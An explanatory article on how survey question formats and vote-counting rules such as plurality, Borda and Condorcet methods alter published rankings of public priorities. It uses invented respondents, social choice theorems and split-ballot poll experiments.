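# How question format and counting rules change stated public priorities

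## Ways of asking for priorities and ways of counting the answers

Surveys of public priorities try to find out which problems, policies or values people put ahead of others. Polling organisations run them before elections, governments use them in planning, and companies use them to decide which product features to build. Pollsters now ask the public the same kind of question about artificial intelligence, and some developers have used such questions to collect values for their AI systems. The results usually appear as a ranked list with a percentage beside each entry.

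Every list of public priorities depends on three decisions: which items to offer, if any, which question format to use, and how to count the answers. The format is the task that the question sets: people may have to rank items, score them, pick a few, or answer in their own words. The counting rule is the procedure that turns individual answers into one list for the group. A stated priority is what a person says matters more than other things in response to a particular question, and the same person's answers can differ considerably from one question to another.

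### One respondent, seven formats

Ana, an invented respondent, has five concerns: health care, rents, schools, crime and roads. In this example, the strength of each concern can be measured directly on a scale from 0 to 100. No real survey can do this, and the numbers serve only as a standard for judging her answers.

| Concern | True strength | Open-ended | Full ranking | Rating (1–5) | Top-2 choice | Select-all | Forced choice | Best-worst score |
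|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 90 | – | 1st | 5 | chosen | ticked | yes | +4 |
| Rents | 88 | "my rent" | 2nd | 5 | chosen | ticked | yes | +1 |
| Schools | 70 | – | 3rd | 4 | – | ticked | yes | 0 |
| Crime | 65 | – | 4th | 4 | – | – | yes | −1 |
| Roads | 30 | – | 5th | 2 | – | – | no | −4 |

An open-ended question gives no list of answers to choose from. Ana's landlord wrote to her this morning about a rent increase, so she answers "my rent". The format records her own words and can reveal a concern that no pollster had thought of. But her answer doesn't show whether she considers health care minor or didn't think of it. Someone must also decide whether to count "my rent" under housing or the cost of living, and that decision changes the published figure.

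In a full ranking, Ana orders every item from most to least important. Her answer shows which concern she considers more important in each of the ten pairs among the five concerns. It doesn't show by how much. Health care and rents are 2 points apart and crime and roads are 35 points apart, but both pairs are one place apart in the ranking. Ranking also takes much more work as the list grows, since ten items make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. *UXR Point of View on Product Feature Prioritization* (2025), a paper on choosing product features, lists this burden among the main drawbacks of ranking. Researchers often shorten the task. In *Two of a kind*, a study of what people value in their work, Moors, Vriens and colleagues (2016) had respondents name their three most important items in order and then the least important one.

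In a rating task, respondents score each item separately on the same scale. Rating is quick and works over the telephone, and it is the only one of the seven tasks in which Ana can report that roads matter to her a little. She can also tie items, and does so twice, so her ratings don't show whether she puts health care or rents first. Respondents can even give every item the same or nearly the same score, which survey researchers call non-differentiation.

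A top-k choice asks respondents to pick a fixed number of items, k, with or without ranking them. If k is two, Ana picks health care and rents, and her answer doesn't distinguish schools, which narrowly missed, from roads. If k is one, she picks health care, which leads rents by two points, and her answer omits rents.

Select-all questions set no such limit: respondents tick every item that applies, each by a private standard of what "applies" means. Ana ticks three boxes and moves on. The blank beside crime might mean "no", or it might mean that she had stopped reading. A forced-choice question removes this doubt by requiring a yes or a no for each item separately, and here Ana says yes to crime. Her four yeses are then all equal. (The term has a rival use. Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, a comparison of ways to measure how strongly people hold opinions, call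 a task "forced-choice" when it makes people give up support for one thing to express support for another.)

The last column comes from best-worst choice, which market researchers also sell as MaxDiff. Respondents see small sets of items and pick the most and the least important in each. Ana sees five sets of four, each leaving out a different one of her five concerns. Her score for an item is the number of times she picked it as most important minus the number of times she picked it as least important. Two picks from a set of four settle the order of five of its six pairs, so the method gets a lot of information from little effort. Anyone who ranks the five concerns in Ana's order and answers consistently gets the same scores, so the gap between health care at +4 and rents at +1 doesn't measure how much more important health care is to her.

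Best-worst choice is useful for long lists. *Using best-worst scaling choice experiments to elicit the most important domains*, a health survey in Singapore, covered 27 aspects of health in sets of three. The researchers made 13 versions of the questionnaire with nine sets in each, so that every pair of aspects appeared together exactly once across all the versions. Someone who fills in one version therefore compares only 27 of the 351 possible pairs directly, and the group's ranking comes from pooling the answers.

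### What a "top priority" can mean

Ana names rents first in her open answer but ranks health care first. The two answers are consistent because rents came to mind first, and she judges health care most important when she sees both.

Salience here means how readily an issue comes to mind. Dennison (2019), in *A review of public issue salience*, calls the concept underspecified and at times contradictory. Some political scientists use "salience" to mean importance itself, while Hanretty, Lauderdale and Vivyan (2019), in *A Choice-Based Measure of Issue Importance in the Electorate*, reserve it for issues on which the parties visibly differ.

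The best-known open question in polling adds a further complication, because it asks for the "most important problem" facing the country. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, argued that the wording runs two things together. An issue is important to a person if it carries weight in her political judgments. It is a problem if she is not getting what she wants. In his formulation the degree to which an issue is an important problem is the product of the two,

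$$IP = b \times |S - Q|^{x},$$

where *b* is the weight she gives the issue, *S* is what she wants, *Q* is what current policy or conditions provide, and *x* allows large gaps to count more than in proportion. Her most important problem is the issue with the largest product.

Suppose that health care works well where Ana lives, so her gap for it is only 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.8 for rents and 0.5 for schools. With *x* at 1 and her strengths as weights, the products are 18 for health care, about 70 for rents and 35 for schools. Rents are therefore her most important problem, although health care matters more to her. If the city then reduces the gap for rents to 0.1, schools become her most important problem, even though neither the schools nor how much she cares about them has changed. The share of people naming an issue can therefore rise because a different problem has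 eased.

Asking directly how important each named issue is avoids that confusion, but it relies on people knowing and reporting how much weight they give each one. Hanretty and colleagues doubt that people can do this. Respondents may hesitate to call an issue unimportant when its inclusion in the survey suggests that it matters, and they may fall back on how much attention the issue has had lately, so their answers may again reflect salience. Cavaillé and colleagues add that nothing limits respondents' use of strong words, so they can call ten policies "very important" without having to choose between them. Cavaillé and colleagues also grant that direct questions should be enough for people with settled opinions and no motive to misreport, so the dispute is partly about how many respondents fit that description.

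"Priority" can also mean something a person would give up other things for. Hanretty and colleagues define importance this way, as the weight an issue carries in a decision, and they infer it from choices. In their conjoint experiment, respondents choose between invented candidates whose positions vary at random. An issue counts as important if candidates lose much support when respondents disagree with them on it.

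Quadratic voting, which Cavaillé and colleagues compared with ordinary rating scales, gives respondents a budget of credits to buy votes for or against proposals. The price is the square of the number of votes on a proposal, so one vote costs one credit, two cost four and three cost nine. If Ana had 25 credits, she might buy three votes each for health care and rents, two for schools, and one each for crime and roads, for a total of 24 credits. A fourth vote for health care would cost seven more credits, equal to the one she has left plus the six she spent on schools, crime and roads.

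Vote budgets and invented candidates have their own weaknesses. They demand more thought, and respondents who find the budget too tight may cut votes more or less at random. The choices are also hypothetical, since they don't put a candidate in office or take away anyone's hospital.

### Relative and absolute answers

A second invented respondent, Ben, barely cares about any of these issues. His strengths are 12 for health care, 10 for rents, 8 for schools, 6 for crime and 2 for roads. Yet his full ranking, top-2 choice and best-worst scores are identical to Ana's. Orme (2009), in *Anchored Scaling in MaxDiff Using Dual Response*, explains that respondents to best-worst questions cannot report that all of the items are important, or that none are. The same is true of any ranking and any top-k choice with a fixed k, so these formats give only relative information.

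Statisticians call such data ipsative, which means that a person's answers depend on one another. The five ranks in a full ranking always add up to 15, so no item can rise unless another falls. If Ana's concern about crime grows from 65 to 75, schools drop from third place to fourth even though her concern about schools hasn't changed. An analyst who tracks ranks over the years could therefore wrongly report that the public had become less concerned about education. Standard statistical methods also need adjusting for ipsative data because they treat the items as free to vary separately.

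Ratings can distinguish Ana from Ben, because Ben gives every item a 1. They provide absolute information, meaning a judgment of each item on its own. But two people may read the same scale differently, so one person's "extremely important" can be another's "fairly important". Budgets do not solve this problem either. Cavaillé and colleagues concede that two respondents who each buy three votes for a proposal may not care about it equally.

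A third respondent, Carla, gives everything a 5. She may have clicked down the column without reading, or she may care a great deal about all five items. Moors and colleagues warn against assuming carelessness, since a person for whom work is central to life has good reason to rate most aspects of work highly. A ranking question would force Carla to put the items in order. If she values them equally, that order would be arbitrary, and researchers could not tell this from the data.

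Whether a survey should collect ratings or rankings depends in part on what a priority or a value is. Moors and colleagues trace the disagreement to two older theorists. The anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn saw values as conceptions of the desirable, which suits ratings. The psychologist Milton Rokeach held that having a value means finding one way of living preferable to its opposite, which suits rankings. The choice also depends on what the survey is for. A council with money for one project needs to know what residents would put first, but it can't learn from a ranking whether anybody wants the roads repaired at all. Some surveys collect both. *Dynamic Surveys* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to group open answers into themes, then has respondents rate and rank the themes. The ranking is included partly for people who rate everything alike.

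### From answers to a published list

The choice of items on a list affects which priorities can rank highest. If the list omits rents, respondents cannot choose them. If it splits health care into hospitals, family doctors and drug prices, people who care about health care may divide their answers among the three, so that none reaches the top.

Analysts have as much choice in how they count the answers as in how they ask the question. They can average ratings or report a threshold share, the percentage of respondents whose rating reaches a chosen cut-off. Ana adds to the totals of two concerns if the cut-off is 5 and four concerns if it is 4. For full rankings, analysts use several rules, which can put different items first from the same answers.

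Top-k choices are normally reported as a top-k share, the percentage of respondents who choose an item among their k. These shares mean little without the length of the list. If everybody picked at random, each item's expected share, called its chance share, would be k divided by the number of items. The chance share is 60 per cent for three picks from a list of five and 15 per cent for three picks from twenty. A concern that 45 per cent of people choose is therefore below the chance share on the short list but three times the chance share on the long one.

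Counting only first choices creates a different distortion. Hanretty and colleagues point out that the share of people who put an issue first is a poor guide to its average importance. In a group of ten people, for example, four might put crime first and give it an importance of 90, while the other six give it 10. Three might put health care first, while all ten give it 80 or more. Crime would lead by four to three on first choices, but its average importance would be 42, compared with at least 80 for health care.

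When people may name several problems in an open answer, the figure for each problem can be a percentage of respondents or of mentions. If 100 respondents make 150 mentions and 50 respondents mention rents, the figure for rents is 50 per cent of respondents or 33 per cent of mentions. If the same 100 people make 200 mentions next year and 50 still mention rents, the share of mentions falls to 25 per cent, although no fewer people are worried about rents. Wlezien uses percentages of respondents for this reason.

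### Testing whether the format matters

Suppose 12 per cent of people name health care in answer to an open question in a March telephone poll. In a June online poll, people pick three items from a list of ten, and 45 per cent pick health care. The format could account for the whole gap. So could a hospital scandal in May, a higher share of patients in the online panel, or a change in the question's wording from "the country" to "your family". Adding respondents to either poll would not help separate these explanations, because all of these factors changed between the two polls.

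A split-ballot experiment isolates the effect of how a question is asked. Researchers randomly assign respondents in a single survey, conducted at one time, to different versions of a question and compare the answers. Fowler (2004) used the method to test question wordings, with about 75 adults answering each version in most of the comparisons. The Pew Research Center uses such experiments to see how extra context or different answer choices affect a result. Random assignment matters because people who sort themselves into groups may differ before the experiment starts, as Miller and Krosnick (2010) explain with the example of a drug trial. Random assignment leaves only chance differences between the groups, and these shrink as the groups grow. With 75 people per version and a share near 50 per cent, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to 16 percentage points between versions. With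 1,000 per version, the figure is about 4.

Even with randomisation, the comparison is valid only if the versions differ solely in the feature being tested. This is hard to arrange when comparing open questions with lists, because a list both changes the task and suggests answers, so the experiment measures the two effects together. A split ballot also cannot show which version comes closer to what people care about without an outside measure, such as what they later choose or give up.

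Each person in a split ballot sees only one version, so the method also cannot show whether the same person would answer differently under another. To test that, researchers give both versions to the same people, though the first may affect answers to the second. Moors and colleagues left two months between the tasks and formed four groups: one ranked twice, one rated twice, one ranked and then rated, and one rated and then ranked. The groups that did the same task twice show how much answers change over two months even when the format stays the same.

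## What theory shows: one set of rankings, several winners

Even if people give the same answers in every question format, the published list of priorities can change with the counting rule. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine individual preferences, isolates this effect by holding each person's full ranking fixed and changing only the rule.

### Four counts of the same 100 rankings

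Suppose that 100 people rank four concerns, A, B, C and D, and that only three different rankings occur among them.

| People | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C | D |
| 35 | D | B | C | A |
| 25 | C | D | A | B |

A positional scoring rule gives an item a fixed number of points for each place in a person's ranking and adds up the points from everyone. A lower place can't get more points than a higher one, and the places can't all get the same number. Top-1 counting, which election specialists call plurality, gives one point for first place and none for the rest. Top-2 and top-3 counting give one point for each of the first two or three places. If people answer a pick-two question by naming the first two items in their rankings, the top-2 count gives the top-2 share that a pollster would publish.

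Jean-Charles de Borda introduced the Borda score in 1770, when he challenged the French Academy's use of plurality to elect its members, according to the mathematician Donald Saari's *Mathematics and Voting* (2008). The score gives 3 points for first place, 2 for second, 1 for third and 0 for fourth. A gets 3 points from each of 40 people, none from 35 and 1 from each of 25, for a total of 145.

| Concern | Top-1 | Top-2 | Top-3 | Borda |
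|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **40** | 40 | 65 | 145 |
| B | 0 | **75** | 75 | 150 |
| C | 25 | 25 | **100** | 150 |
| D | 35 | 60 | 60 | **155** |

Each of the four rules produces a different winner. A has the most first-place rankings, but 35 people rank it last. B wins the top-2 count because 75 people rank it second, though nobody ranks it first. C wins the top-3 count because nobody ranks it last, and choosing three of four items is the same as choosing one to leave out. D wins none of these counts but has the highest Borda score. That score is the sum of the other three columns, because a first-place ranking is included in all three counts, a second-place ranking in two, and a third-place ranking in one.

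A theorem of Saari's, stated in teaching notes from Colgate University, covers any list of three or more items, not just four. For a list of *n* items, some set of rankings produces a different winner under each count from top-1 to top-(*n*−1), and the one remaining item wins on Borda.

Some of the leads are small. If six of the 40 people who rank A first swapped A and B, D would win the top-1 count with 35 to A's 34, and B would win the Borda count with 156 to D's 155. The top-2 and top-3 counts would not change.

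### Comparing the items in pairs

In pairwise majority comparison, the analyst takes each pair of items and checks which one more people rank higher. An item that beats every other item is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who studied the method in 1785.

The 100 people have no Condorcet winner. A beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40. Every person's ranking is consistent, but the majorities run in a circle, which theorists call a Condorcet cycle. D beats A and B, each by 60 to 40, but isn't a Condorcet winner either because it loses to C by 65 to 35.

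Analysts who rely on pairwise comparison therefore need a fallback rule for cycles. One such rule, minimax, selects the item whose worst defeat is the narrowest. Here it selects A, which never loses by more than 60 to 40 but has the lowest Borda score of the four items.

The rules can also disagree when there is no cycle. In one of Saari's examples, 11 people rank three candidates. Three rank them A, B, C; two rank them A, C, B; two rank them B, C, A; and four rank them C, B, A. A wins the top-1 count with 5 votes, B wins the top-2 count with 9, and C wins on Borda with 12 points. C is also the Condorcet winner, while A, the plurality winner, loses to each of the others by 6 to 5.

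An item that loses every pairwise contest can win under plurality but never under Borda. Its Borda score is the total number of votes it collects across those contests, so losing all of them puts it below the average score.

Saari argues for Borda from symmetry. If one person ranks C, A, B and another ranks B, A, C, their rankings are exact opposites, so he thinks they should cancel out and leave a three-way tie. Top-1 counting gives B and C a point each and A nothing, while top-2 counting puts A ahead with two points. Borda gives each item two points, and no other positional rule produces the tie. He applies the same reasoning to three people who rank A, B, C, then B, C, A, then C, A, B. Each item takes each place once, so he regards the result as a tie, but pairwise comparison produces a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

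Other researchers rank the methods differently. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods* covers about 4,000 real elections and favours Condorcet methods and instant runoff, which it found the least prone to spoilers (losing candidates whose presence changes the winner). In an instant runoff, officials repeatedly eliminate the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfer those ballots to each voter's next remaining choice.

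The disagreement is about whether the items a person ranks between A and B should affect the contest between A and B. Borda treats a gap of three places as a stronger preference than a gap of one. That is reasonable only if a larger gap in the ranking reflects a stronger feeling, which it did not in Ana's case.

### How many orders one set of rankings can support

Saari asked how far the results could diverge if the analyst could use any positional weights at all. He gave the answer in *Millions of Election Outcomes from a Single Profile* (1992), where a "profile" is the list of everyone's rankings. For *n* items, the largest possible number of different strict orders, meaning orders without ties, is

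$$n! - (n-1)! = (n-1)\,(n-1)!$$

The theorem assumes that everyone gives a complete and consistent ranking and that the rankings stay fixed while the weights vary. It also shows that for every whole number from 1 up to the maximum, some set of rankings yields exactly that many strict orders. The maximum is 4 of the 6 possible orders for three items, 18 of 24 for four items, and more than three million for ten items.

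The 100 rankings above come close to the limit. Any positional rule for four items is, apart from scale, a weighted mix of the top-1, top-2 and top-3 counts. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the weights in the mix and add up to 1, the scores are

$$\begin{aligned} A &= 40a + 40b + 65c, & B &= 75b + 75c,\\ C &= 25a + 25b + 100c, & D &= 35a + 60b + 60c. \end{aligned}$$

Subtracting one concern's score from another's shows which weights put it ahead. A finishes above C whenever *c* is below 0.3, and above D whenever *b* is below 0.2. B finishes above C only when *b* exceeds one third, so no positional rule can put both A above D and B above C. Each of the six pairs has one such dividing line, and together the lines split the possible weights into 17 regions, each with its own strict order, one fewer than the maximum of 18. Depending on the weights, any of the four concerns can finish anywhere from first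 to last. Under Borda, which weights the three counts equally, B and C tie.

Saari's maximum describes what is possible for some set of rankings under some weights. It doesn't measure how often real opinions look like that, and no pollster would use most of the possible weights. But three of the rules in the example correspond to pick-one, pick-two and pick-three questions, which are ordinary survey practice. The more modest result, that a few common rules can give different winners, therefore matters more for polls.

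Saari and his colleague Maria Tataru also estimated how likely positional rules are to disagree when a very large electorate ranks three candidates. They assumed that voters are, on average, evenly spread over the six possible rankings, which makes for a close contest. Under that assumption, the probability that the candidates' order depends on the positional rule is 0.69. The estimate does not cover contests with a clear favourite, and a change in the order need not affect first place.

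### When the rules agree

If one item leads the top-1 count, the top-2 count and every later count up to top-(*n*−1), it wins under every positional rule, because each such rule is a weighted sum of those counts. The same test can compare any two items. A pollster who has full rankings can therefore check with simple arithmetic whether the choice of positional rule affects a published order.

Agreement is also more likely when people's preferences share a structure. Suppose the options lie along a line, such as left to right in politics, and everyone prefers options closer to their own favourite. These preferences, which theorists call single-peaked, rule out majority cycles. Real preferences need not fit the pattern perfectly. Barbaro and Kurella (2025) explain in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* that cycles become less likely as preferences become less random.

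A common theoretical benchmark treats every division of the electorate among the possible rankings as equally likely. *Computations of volumes in five candidates elections* reports that, under this assumption, a Condorcet winner exists in about 94 per cent of cases with three candidates and 75 per cent with five. When one exists, plurality, which counts only first choices, selects it 88 per cent of the time with three candidates but 61 per cent with five. Borda's rate falls much less, from 91 to 85 per cent.

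Political elections show far fewer cycles than the benchmark predicts. Barbaro and Kurella used surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries, converting respondents' ratings of parties or candidates on an 11-point scale into rankings. They found no cycles in the 212 parliamentary elections and one in the 41 presidential elections, in Peru in 2011. That cycle disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented voters.

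*BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) found a Condorcet winner in the ranked ballots of 536 of 538 American elections, 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections and all 328 Australian elections. Of 22,309 polls that people had set up on a free internet voting service, only 73.6 per cent had one. The polls with a winner averaged 33 ballots and nine options. Ties are common among so few voters, so some of the other polls may have lacked a winner because of a tie rather than a cycle.

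The rare exceptions do occur in real elections. In head-to-head comparisons from a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. In the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, Andy Montroll was the Condorcet winner, but plurality would have elected Kurt Wright and the city's instant runoff elected Bob Kiss.

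Different voting rules often choose the same winner in real elections. *The Unexpected Empirical Consensus Among Consensus Methods* compared Condorcet, Borda and plurality results for four American Psychological Association elections, each with five candidates. The Association for Psychological Science, in *The Unexpected Consensus Among Voting Methods*, reports strong support for agreement among the rules. McCune and McCune (2024) found that most pairs of rules usually agreed across a larger set of American elections. Plurality and a version of Borda agreed least, choosing the same winner about 76 per cent of the time, according to *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025).

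Boehmer and Schaar (2022), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, reached a similar figure with very different data. They drew small "elections", each with 30 rankings of 15 options, from sports results, music charts, and indicators for cities and countries. A Condorcet winner existed in 86 per cent of them. Borda and plurality chose the same winner in 74 per cent, while instant runoff and a two-round version of plurality agreed in 96 per cent. In cases without a Condorcet winner, agreement fell by 27 to 48 percentage points for every pair of rules except instant runoff and two-round plurality.

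Their comparison of complete orders is more troubling for surveys, because pollsters publish the whole list. The rules agreed much less on the order than on the winner. Only Borda and two rules based on pairwise comparison had average rank correlations above 0.5 with one another, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. Boehmer and Schaar point out that 30 rankings give plurality little information, so a poll of 1,000 people should do better. Their city data, which treat quality-of-life indicators as voters, had a Condorcet winner only 37 per cent of the time, and most rules produced unrelated orders.

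None of these collections contains rankings of public concerns. Parties lie roughly along a political line, which makes agreement more likely. Health care, rents and roads have no obvious line, so cycles, which are almost absent from elections, may be more common in lists of priorities. The evidence so far suggests that top-1 counting and Borda will disagree about first place in perhaps one case in four, and more often about lower places.

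### The arithmetic of top-k shares

When every respondent picks exactly *k* of *m* items, the top-*k* shares add up to *k* times 100 per cent. The average share is therefore *k*/*m* whatever people's priorities are, and this is also the chance share. In the example, the average is 25 per cent for one pick, 50 for two and 75 for three. A's share rises from 40 per cent with one pick to 65 per cent with three, but falls from 15 points above the chance share to 10 points below it.

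If people may pick "up to" *k* items, the total varies with how many picks they use, and *k*/*m* no longer gives the correct chance share.

When the total is fixed, splitting one concern into two list items can change the result for all the others. Suppose a pollster splits A into A1 and A2, such as hospitals and family doctors. Everyone ranks the two side by side in A's old place, with people divided as evenly as possible over which comes first. The list now has five items, so Borda gives 4 points for first place and 0 for last.

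| Concern | Top-1 before | Top-1 after | Top-2 before | Top-2 after | Borda before | Borda after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, or each half of A | 40 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 145 | 195 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 75 | 35 | 150 | 185 |
| C | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 150 | 210 |
| D | 35 | 35 | 60 | 60 | 155 | 215 |

With one pick each, A's 40 supporters divide between its two halves, and A drops from first place to a tie for third. With two picks, they choose both halves. Each half keeps A's full share, but B falls from 75 to 35 and D takes the lead. If those 40 people instead thought one pick was enough to register the concern and gave the other to B, B would keep its 75 and each half of A would get only 20. Splitting an item can thus lower both halves or lower a competitor, depending on how people use their remaining picks.

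Under Borda, the split lifts A from last place to a tie for third, ahead of B. If all 100 people preferred A1 to A2, A1 would score 245 and win outright. An organisation that wanted to promote a concern would therefore list it twice under Borda and once under top-1 counting.

Removing an item can be just as disruptive. In another of Saari's examples, A is the first choice of 9 people out of 30, B of 8, C of 7 and D of 6. When C is removed, two of its supporters move to B and five to D. D now leads with 11, followed by B with 10 and A with 9. This reverses their previous order, although nobody has changed their mind about any of the three.

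### What a short ballot leaves out

A top-*k* choice leaves out most of the information in a full ranking. Picking three items from ten, without ordering them, shows that each of the three ranks above each of the other seven, which settles 21 of the 45 pairs. Putting the three in order settles three more. Picking three from twenty, again unordered, settles 51 of 190. In general, an unordered pick of *k* items from *m* settles *k*(*m*−*k*) pairs, which is largest when people pick half the list. Participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget, often uses short ballots of this kind.

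The missing pairs can change a result. Suppose the 100 people list only their first two concerns in order, and the analyst treats any listed concern as beating any unlisted one. D still beats A and B by 60 to 40. On the full rankings C beats D by 65 to 35, but 40 of those 65 people list neither concern, so D now beats C by 35 to 25. D therefore appears to be a Condorcet winner, and the cycle disappears from the data. If the analyst computes Borda scores and divides the unused points equally among the unlisted concerns, C falls from joint second place to last, with 112.5 points.

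Most research on shortened ballots concerns instant runoffs. *Ballot Length in Instant Runoff Voting* (2022) notes that, in theory, changing how many candidates voters may rank can produce many different winners. One of the real elections it examined had three different winners at different limits. In the Burlington election, a limit of two names would have left the outcome a toss-up. *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (Dickerson, Martin and McCune, 2023) applied different limits to 1,171 real elections and found that a limit of three or more names rarely changed the winner.

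Evidence on other rules comes from simulations. *Partially Informed Elections* (2023) summarises work by Manel Ayadi on several rules, including Borda. When voters' rankings clustered closely around a common order, even heavily shortened ballots usually produced the same winner as full ballots. In simulations of instant runoffs, Kilgour and colleagues found that this became less likely as ballots got shorter.

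These results offer only limited reassurance about surveys, because they concern the winner and a survey report usually gives the whole list. The ballots also record the order of the names, which an instant runoff needs but an ordinary pick-three question leaves out. Researchers usually shorten existing rankings and assume that voters would have given the same first few names on a shorter form, but respondents might choose differently when they have only three picks.

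Few studies collect answers in several formats about items whose correct order is known. In *SP-Rank*, Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2026) asked 1,152 people about the populations of countries, the box-office earnings of films and the auction prices of paintings. They randomly assigned participants to formats that included naming the top item, picking the top two or three, and ranking every item shown. Each question showed four or five items, and they combined the answers into one long ranking.

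The counting rule made a large difference even with complete answers. From full rankings of four items at a time, a rule that counts pairwise victories produced an order of 50 items that correlated at only 0.13 with the true order. Maximin, which judges each item by its worst pairwise result, reached 0.40. For a separate list of 36 items, with participants picking three of the five shown, the correlations were 0.08 and 0.41. Both rules used the same answers in each case, so the gap comes from the counting alone. People's values have no true order to check against, so an analyst with two such lists has no comparable way to tell which is more accurate.

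## Experiments comparing open questions with fixed lists

In the examples so far, people ranked a list that somebody else had written. Several experiments have compared such lists with open-ended questions, and the two formats produced results that differ by much more than chance would explain.

Pollsters today mostly use closed questions, which offer a fixed set of answers. Pasek and Krosnick (2009), in *Optimizing Survey Questionnaire Design in Political Science*, report that open questions fell from a peak of 33 per cent of questions in major news organisations' surveys in 1936 to 8 per cent by 1972. They suspect that pollsters switched more for convenience than because closed questions were better. Closed questions are quicker to ask, and nobody has to read and sort the answers.

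### Two presidential elections

In the week of Barack Obama's election, Pew Research Center asked voters which one issue had mattered most to their vote (*November 2008 Re-Interview Survey Final Topline*, 2008). One group of 744 answered in their own words, and another 756 chose from five issues that interviewers read out in random order.

| Issue | Own words (%) | First choice from the list (%) |
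|---|---|---|
| Economy | 38 | 58 |
| War in Iraq | 6 | 10 |
| Health care | 4 | 8 |
| Terrorism | 7 | 8 |
| Energy policy | 1 | 6 |
| Anything else | 48 | 8 |
| No answer | 8 | 2 |

The economy came first in both formats, but its share was 20 points higher with the list. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 5 points between groups of this size. The open answers add up to 112 per cent because interviewers accepted more than one issue per person. That can only have raised the figures in the first column, so it doesn't explain the economy's lower share there.

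The "anything else" row covers answers that weren't among the five issues on the list. When people answered freely, these included taxes (6 per cent), abortion (4 per cent), the candidates' experience and a wish for change. People given the list could still volunteer such answers, but only 8 per cent did. Most people who would otherwise have named something else seem to have chosen one of the listed issues, and this raised the economy's share the most.

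Four years earlier, the question format had changed which issue came first. Mystery Pollster (2004), a polling blog, describes an experiment in which Pew gave a random half of its sample the seven issues from the national exit poll. "Moral values" led with 27 per cent. The other half answered in their own words. According to Pew's figures, Iraq led in that group with 27 per cent, followed by the economy with 14 and moral values with 9.

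In the 2008 election, during a financial crisis, the economy led by so much that it would have come first with either question. No issue dominated in 2004, so the list could change which one came first. Recent American polls look more like 2008. Shin (2025), in *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits*, found that the economy and inflation topped the "most important problem" answers in both parties. Napolitan News Service (2026) regularly asks about issues in both formats, and economic issues come first in each. Agreement on such a clear leader is little evidence that the formats would agree on the rest of the list.

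### Naming an issue or rating it

Shortly before the 2012 election, KFF, an American health policy organisation, compared an open question with ratings in *What Issues Are Most Important To Voters in This Election?* (2012). One group of voters named the most important issue in their vote for president and could give up to two answers. A separate group rated each of nine issues as extremely, very, somewhat or less than somewhat important. The figures below are for likely voters.

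| Issue | Named in own words (%) | Rated extremely important (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Economy and jobs | 59 | 52 |
| Health care | 21 | 37 (health reform law), 36 (Medicare) |
| Foreign policy | 18 | seventh of nine |
| Budget deficit | 8 | 38 |
| Taxes | 5 | 34 |

The economy again came first in both versions, but the order below it changed. Foreign policy was third when people volunteered an issue but seventh when they rated the list. The deficit rose from 8 per cent in the open version to 38 per cent on the list, where it was nearly tied for second with the two health care items and taxes.

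Some of the 30-point gap for the deficit may come from voters who hadn't forgotten about it. Someone who thinks first of jobs, then of health care and then of the deficit can name only two of them, but can rate all three as extremely important. KFF changed the task along with the list, so its experiment can't separate the effect of a reminder from the effect of removing the limit on answers. The rankings in the two columns are easier to compare than the percentages, though the change of task can affect them too. Pew's 2008 experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the list because both groups had to say which one issue mattered most.

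The candidates' final debate may also have widened the gap on foreign policy. KFF interviewed voters from 18 to 23 October, and the debate, which was on foreign policy, took place on 22 October. Both groups answered during the same period, so the debate alone does not explain why their answers differed. But it probably brought foreign policy to mind, and that should increase mentions of an issue more when people have to think of it themselves than when they choose from a list.

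The format also affected what the poll showed about particular groups. Among Republican likely voters, 58 per cent rated the deficit extremely important, second only to the economy. Only 12 per cent named it in answer to the open question, barely enough to put it in their top five. A journalist could have used the ratings to describe a party preoccupied with government debt, a subject that would hardly have come up in a story based on the open answers.

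In both versions, older voters gave higher priority than younger voters to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, but the size of the difference varied greatly. Half of voters aged 65 and over rated it extremely important, compared with 32 per cent of younger voters. About 10 per cent of the older group named it without prompting, compared with 1 per cent of the younger group. The gap was wider in the ratings, at 18 percentage points compared with 9 in the open answers. However, older voters were about ten times as likely as younger voters to name Medicare unprompted, and only about one and a half times as likely to rate it extremely important.

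### How a list changes the answers

Reading a list reminds people of things they would not have thought of. Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott reported two experiments on this in the journal *Science* in 1987, one on national problems and one on world events. They concluded that neither open nor closed questions could safely be used to determine even the relative order of the public's choices. In a 1986 survey about the most important event or change of the previous 50 years, only 1 per cent of respondents volunteered the invention of the computer, but 30 per cent chose it when it was on the list, according to a review of Schuman's 2008 book published on the politics website Good Authority.

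People who saw the computer on the list had only a few other events to compare it with. If the list had included antibiotics or the contraceptive pill, some of them might have chosen those instead. A list favours the items on it both by reminding people of them and by leaving out alternatives, so it would be a mistake to treat the 30 per cent as the true figure and the 1 per cent as a failure of memory.

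Schuman and Stanley Presser had found a similar problem in 1979, when they asked people what they would most prefer in a job. Their closed version offered high income, no danger of being fired, short hours, chances for advancement, and important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. Nearly 60 per cent of the answers to the open version fell outside this list, according to *Wiki surveys*, part of the online social research textbook Bit by Bit.

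Respondents rarely volunteer an answer that isn't on the list. Schuman thought this mattered more than the small wording changes that critics of polls usually worry about, because people feel bound to answer within the question's framework even when the interviewer invites other answers. Pasek and Krosnick cite several earlier studies with the same result. Adding an "other" box to the end of a list therefore does little to make up for missing options.

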